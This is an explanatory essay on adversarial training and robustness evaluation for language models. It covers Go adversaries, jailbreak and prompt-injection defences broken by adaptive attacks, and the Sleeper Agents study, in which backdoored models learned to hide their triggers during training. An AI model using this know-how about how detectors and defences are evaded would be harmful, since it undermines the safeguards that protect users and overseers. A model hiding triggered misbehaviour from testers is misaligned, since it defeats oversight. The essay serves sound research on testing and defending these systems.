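A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to an embedding but cannot follow it in small steps. Suppose each embedding were a single number and the vocabulary had three tokens, at 0, 1 and 3. If the gradient at 0 points towards higher numbers, the attacker cannot move to 0.01, because no token has that value. The nearest choice is 1, and the gradient at 0 poorly predicts the effect of a step that large.

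Attackers therefore have to search, which takes a lot of computation. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to choose 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). That is 256,000 queries, whereas AutoAttack averages fewer than 7,000 per image.

The attacker's options are also open-ended. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the budget for images keeps the correct answer fixed, since replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its developer has forbidden. The developer wants no input to produce that content, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. The same is true of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker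 plants in a document or web page for a model to read while it works for someone else.

Checking whether an attack succeeded is harder too. For an image classifier, researchers only have to compare two labels, but deciding whether a page of text is harmful takes judgement, and they mostly leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. But a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

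Measured robust accuracy on images is an upper bound on the true figure, but when an unreliable judge decides whether an attack succeeded, the measurement can be too high or too low. One of the automated attacks used by Nasr and colleagues learned to raise its score without defeating the defence, so they checked all their reported successes by hand.

No certified bound exists to compare with these figures. Proving one requires a limited set of inputs and a formal definition of failure, and Rando and colleagues argue that both are missing for language models.

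### A classifier for injurious text

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at adversarial training without a limit on how much an attack may change the input. The system, built at Redwood Research, adds a sentence to a three-sentence excerpt from a story, and a classifier has to block any continuation in which a character is injured.

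Contractors attacked the classifier by writing passages that described injuries but that it rated as safe. Ziegler and colleagues added automatic paraphrases of these passages, then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples so far. Adversarial examples made up 11% of the final 166,210 training passages.

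They measured robustness by the average time a contractor needed to find one adversarial example.

| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, both with the tool and without it. But contractors with the tool needed only six minutes longer to fool the final classifier than contractors without it had needed to fool the original, so the better attack cancelled most of the gain.

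The classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages in the ordinary test set before adversarial training and two afterwards. Ordinary performance had therefore not suffered, although with so few misses the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The low number of misses also depended on a very strict threshold, since the classifier blocked any passage that scored above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones.

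The team later wrote that its first public account had been too positive and misleading about how much the project had accomplished. The project had aimed for a system that never let an injury through, as far as anyone could tell, and the result fell well short. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a passage in which a character plainly and violently dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones in training.

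The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' passages. If so, the doubled times are weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack. But the team did not consider the project a clear negative result, since better training choices might have worked.

### Go programs that beat one adversary and lose to the next

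The rules of Go determine who wins, so no judge is needed to decide whether an attack on a Go program succeeded. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go as a favourable case for robustness because the best programs play far better than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and a program need not give up playing strength to become robust.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a Go program trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Amateur players can beat the adversary, but it won 97% of its games against a KataGo network from 2022. The adversary's main strategy, the cyclic attack, exploits KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a ring.

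Tseng and colleagues use three standards instead of a budget. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Training an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation. The program should also be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching longer before each move. They measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines, and 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

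KataGo's developer began adversarial training in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-made cyclic positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then no longer won any games. But after further training against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* still called it plausible that much more adversarial training would make KataGo impractical to exploit.

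Tseng and colleagues tested later networks that had received more than twice as much adversarial training. They fine-tuned an adversary against one of these networks, which raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% as much computation as the defence. They also found a new attack that does not use rings. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of their new adversaries to the training games, but another adversary then beat the May 2024 network.

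Tseng and colleagues next tried a more thorough form of adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary learned to beat the improved program. The researchers also trained a program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to test whether the architecture caused the vulnerability.

| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
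|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Later cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
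| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, so testing it only against that adversary would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved. The adversaries all used variations of the cyclic attack that look minor to a human player, but the program did not generalise smoothly from one to another.

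The rows for the program after nine rounds also show that measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of adversary. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of its games when the program used 4,096 visits. The final adversary of the series won 42%, even though the program searched 16 times as much. More search normally makes the program harder to beat, so the 4% mostly reflects a weak adversary rather than a robust program.

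The defense may have failed partly because the program trained against too few adversaries. Training against PGD gives an image classifier new adversarial examples in every batch, but in the nine rounds of Go training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a much larger collection of attacks might still produce a robust Go program, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation.

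### Training language models on searched prompts

Adversarial training of a language model has the same bottleneck. The benchmark *HarmBench* (2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 language models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), the benchmark's judge is a language model trained to approximate human verdicts, and it agrees with them about as well as GPT-4 does.

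*HarmBench* also introduces an adversarial training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). During safety training, an automated attack searches for prompts that draw harmful answers, and the model learns to refuse them. The paper calls the method highly efficient and reports state-of-the-art robustness against GCG. Robustness to one attack is weak evidence of robustness to others, especially since people often find jailbreaks that automated searches miss.

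Searching for adversarial text still takes a lot of computation. At GCG's full 256,000 queries per prompt, one pass over 1,000 harmful requests would take 256 million queries. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes training on such attacks as often impractical, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives the same reason for avoiding them.

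### Training on perturbed internal representations

Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, describe a way around the search. Their attack changes the embeddings directly and ignores whether any real text would produce the result. Writing E(x) for the embeddings of a harmful request x, and h for a harmful answer, an attack of this kind looks for the perturbation δ that solves

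max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of log p(h | E(x) + δ)

where p is the probability the model gives to the answer. *MixAT* (2025) sets out this problem alongside the discrete ones. The budget ε is back, and so are gradient steps of any size.

Xhonneux and Günnemann's algorithm, CAT, adds two losses. One trains the model to resist these perturbations, and the other trains it on ordinary requests so that it doesn't become safe but useless by refusing everything. A variant, CAPO, adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, which removes the need for ordinary requests. Computing the perturbations takes orders of magnitude less computation than searching for adversarial text.

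Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the model, to its internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a first part f, which turns text into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. Each training prompt x comes with a harmless answer and a harmful one. PGD, the attack from image classification, searches for a change to f(x) of limited ℓ2 norm that steers g towards the harmful answer. The model then learns to give the harmless answer despite this change.

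Image classifiers are usually trained and tested on perturbations from the same set, but here the two sets differ. In the example with tokens at 0, 1 and 3, training with a budget of 0.5 around 0 never reaches another token, while a real attacker can change tokens and add as many as the model accepts. A model that resists every perturbation in this budget is therefore not guaranteed to resist any new text.

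Even so, Xhonneux and Günnemann report that robustness to the continuous perturbations carries over to text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on linear transformers, which are much simpler than real language models. In that setting, an upper bound on the error under text-like attacks falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows. The paper also adds a regulariser to CAT and tests the modified method on six language models with six common jailbreak attacks. *MixAT* also trains on some text attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* reports that MixAT's running time is close to CAT's.

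These results make the method promising, but a low success rate for common attacks does not show how well it would resist an attack designed specifically against it. Rando and colleagues include latent training among the ad hoc defences whose security nobody can quantify.

### A behaviour that training hid from the test

Adversarial training can also hide a fault without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the input, and then to act harmfully. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so the harmful behaviour became harder to find.

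Suppose a model misbehaves on its exact trigger and on 50 inputs that resemble it. Testers who don't know the trigger find 30 of the 50 and train the model to behave well on them. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to distinguish the exact trigger from similar inputs and keep misbehaving on it. In both cases, the testers' attacks fail and the training loss is low.

One-step training of image classifiers had the same ambiguity, but attacks with a few more gradient steps revealed the difference. A search for an unknown trigger may never find it, however long the search runs.

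Hubinger and colleagues planted the triggers deliberately, so their experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces such behaviour. It does show that a falling failure rate during adversarial training is not enough to conclude that a model has lost the behaviour.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models against attacks adapted to them, as researchers had done for image defences since 2018. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

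The researchers used four kinds of attack: a gradient attack, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model proposes new attempts, and attacks written by people. They did not limit the attacker to a small amount of computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all.

Seven of the defences protect AI agents against prompt injection without changing the underlying model. Spotlighting marks trusted text and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, both to help the model keep to the user's task. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions.

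Nasr and colleagues tested these on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools such as email. The table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with their automated search, which could make up to 800 queries per case. The last column gives the share of benchmark tasks that the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed |
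|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so that test alone would have made the model look perfectly secure. PIGuard did best against the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with it the agent completed barely half as many tasks as before. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how the defence works, and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

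Two of the remaining five defences, RPO and Data Sentinel, do not retrain the protected model. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against it in 98% of cases, and the gradient attack in 96%. Data Sentinel uses a hidden test phrase to detect injections. Its developers had reported that it missed almost none, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

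The other three defences train the model on adversarial examples. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases on HarmBench. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, failed in every case tested. The automated search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo from the 2% its developers had reported to 96%.

MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, which makes it possible to compare the same model before and after training.

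| Model | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Training removed six-sevenths of the fixed attack's successes but only 4% of the search's, though the search took about two and a half times as much work as before.

Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to adversarial training of image classifiers on weak or precomputed perturbations. They write that only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training recompute their attacks during training, but none was among the 12. The study is therefore strong evidence against training on fixed examples, but it does not show how well methods that recompute attacks work. The Go program that lost after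 nine rounds is a reason to doubt those methods, since it had trained against a series of new adversaries.

People were the strongest attackers. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios where they could compare participants with the search, at least one participant always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. But the best participant to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search.

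This is the opposite of what happens with images, where simple programs find adversarial examples far better than people do. It is also a problem for adversarial training, which needs many attacks, because only programs can produce that many at reasonable cost.

### Why progress is becoming harder to measure

Rando and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, argue that these difficulties may leave the field with another decade of work and little real progress. Besides unreliable judges and unlimited attackers, they say that experiments are hard to repeat. Many leading models are available only through services run by their developers, who change the models without notice. If an attack stops working, the model may have become more robust, or someone may have blocked that prompt.

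Rando and colleagues also discuss replies to their view. One is that progress should be slower now because researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never output, let alone test that it never does. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrower problems with formal definitions, as they once did with small perturbations. Limiting the attacker to a prefix of fixed length would be one such problem.

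In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) that classifies attacks and their mitigations and defines the vocabulary. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on AI agents, which it calls "agentic SI systems", where SI stands for super intelligence. NIST intends the draft to inform later standards and guides for assessing security, and is accepting comments until 18 December 2026. A shared vocabulary would make it easier to compare claims about adversarial training, but what a test can find would still depend on the attack used.

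### The case for partial robustness

Developers can answer much of this criticism on practical grounds: a defence that fails against a determined expert may still stop most people who try, or make an attack take longer. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, and that companies' layered defences have clearly helped to protect users from harmful content. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

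Google DeepMind combined several of these measures for its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers fine-tuning on adversarial examples, alone and with other defences, and tests defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100% of cases, with a median of 13 queries. The model therefore lacked strong protection against this attack, but the result does not show how much the fine-tuning helped, because there was no comparison with a version that lacked it.

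Where a comparison exists, adversarial training made attacks harder. Contractors took twice as long to fool the injury classifier, and attackers needed about two and a half times as many queries against MetaSecAlign as against the model it came from. In Go, the fine-tuned adversary of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* needed more computation for each point of win rate than the original adversary had needed against an undefended network.

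How much such increases matter depends on the attacker. A defence that takes 37 queries to break may stop someone who gives up after ten, but not a program that sends queries automatically. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence which a cluster of processors can overcome in a day should not count as truly secure. Rando and colleagues think progress in the average case may be real, but they see hardly any in the worst case. They add that rare successful attacks become more dangerous as models become more capable.

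Estimating how long it takes to fool a classifier also requires a strong attack. Ziegler and colleagues' tool reduced the time contractors needed to fool the original classifier by 35%, and the adversarially trained one by 41%, from 44 minutes to 26. The 44-minute figure therefore overstated the time needed to fool the trained classifier, and a better tool might reduce the time below 26 minutes.
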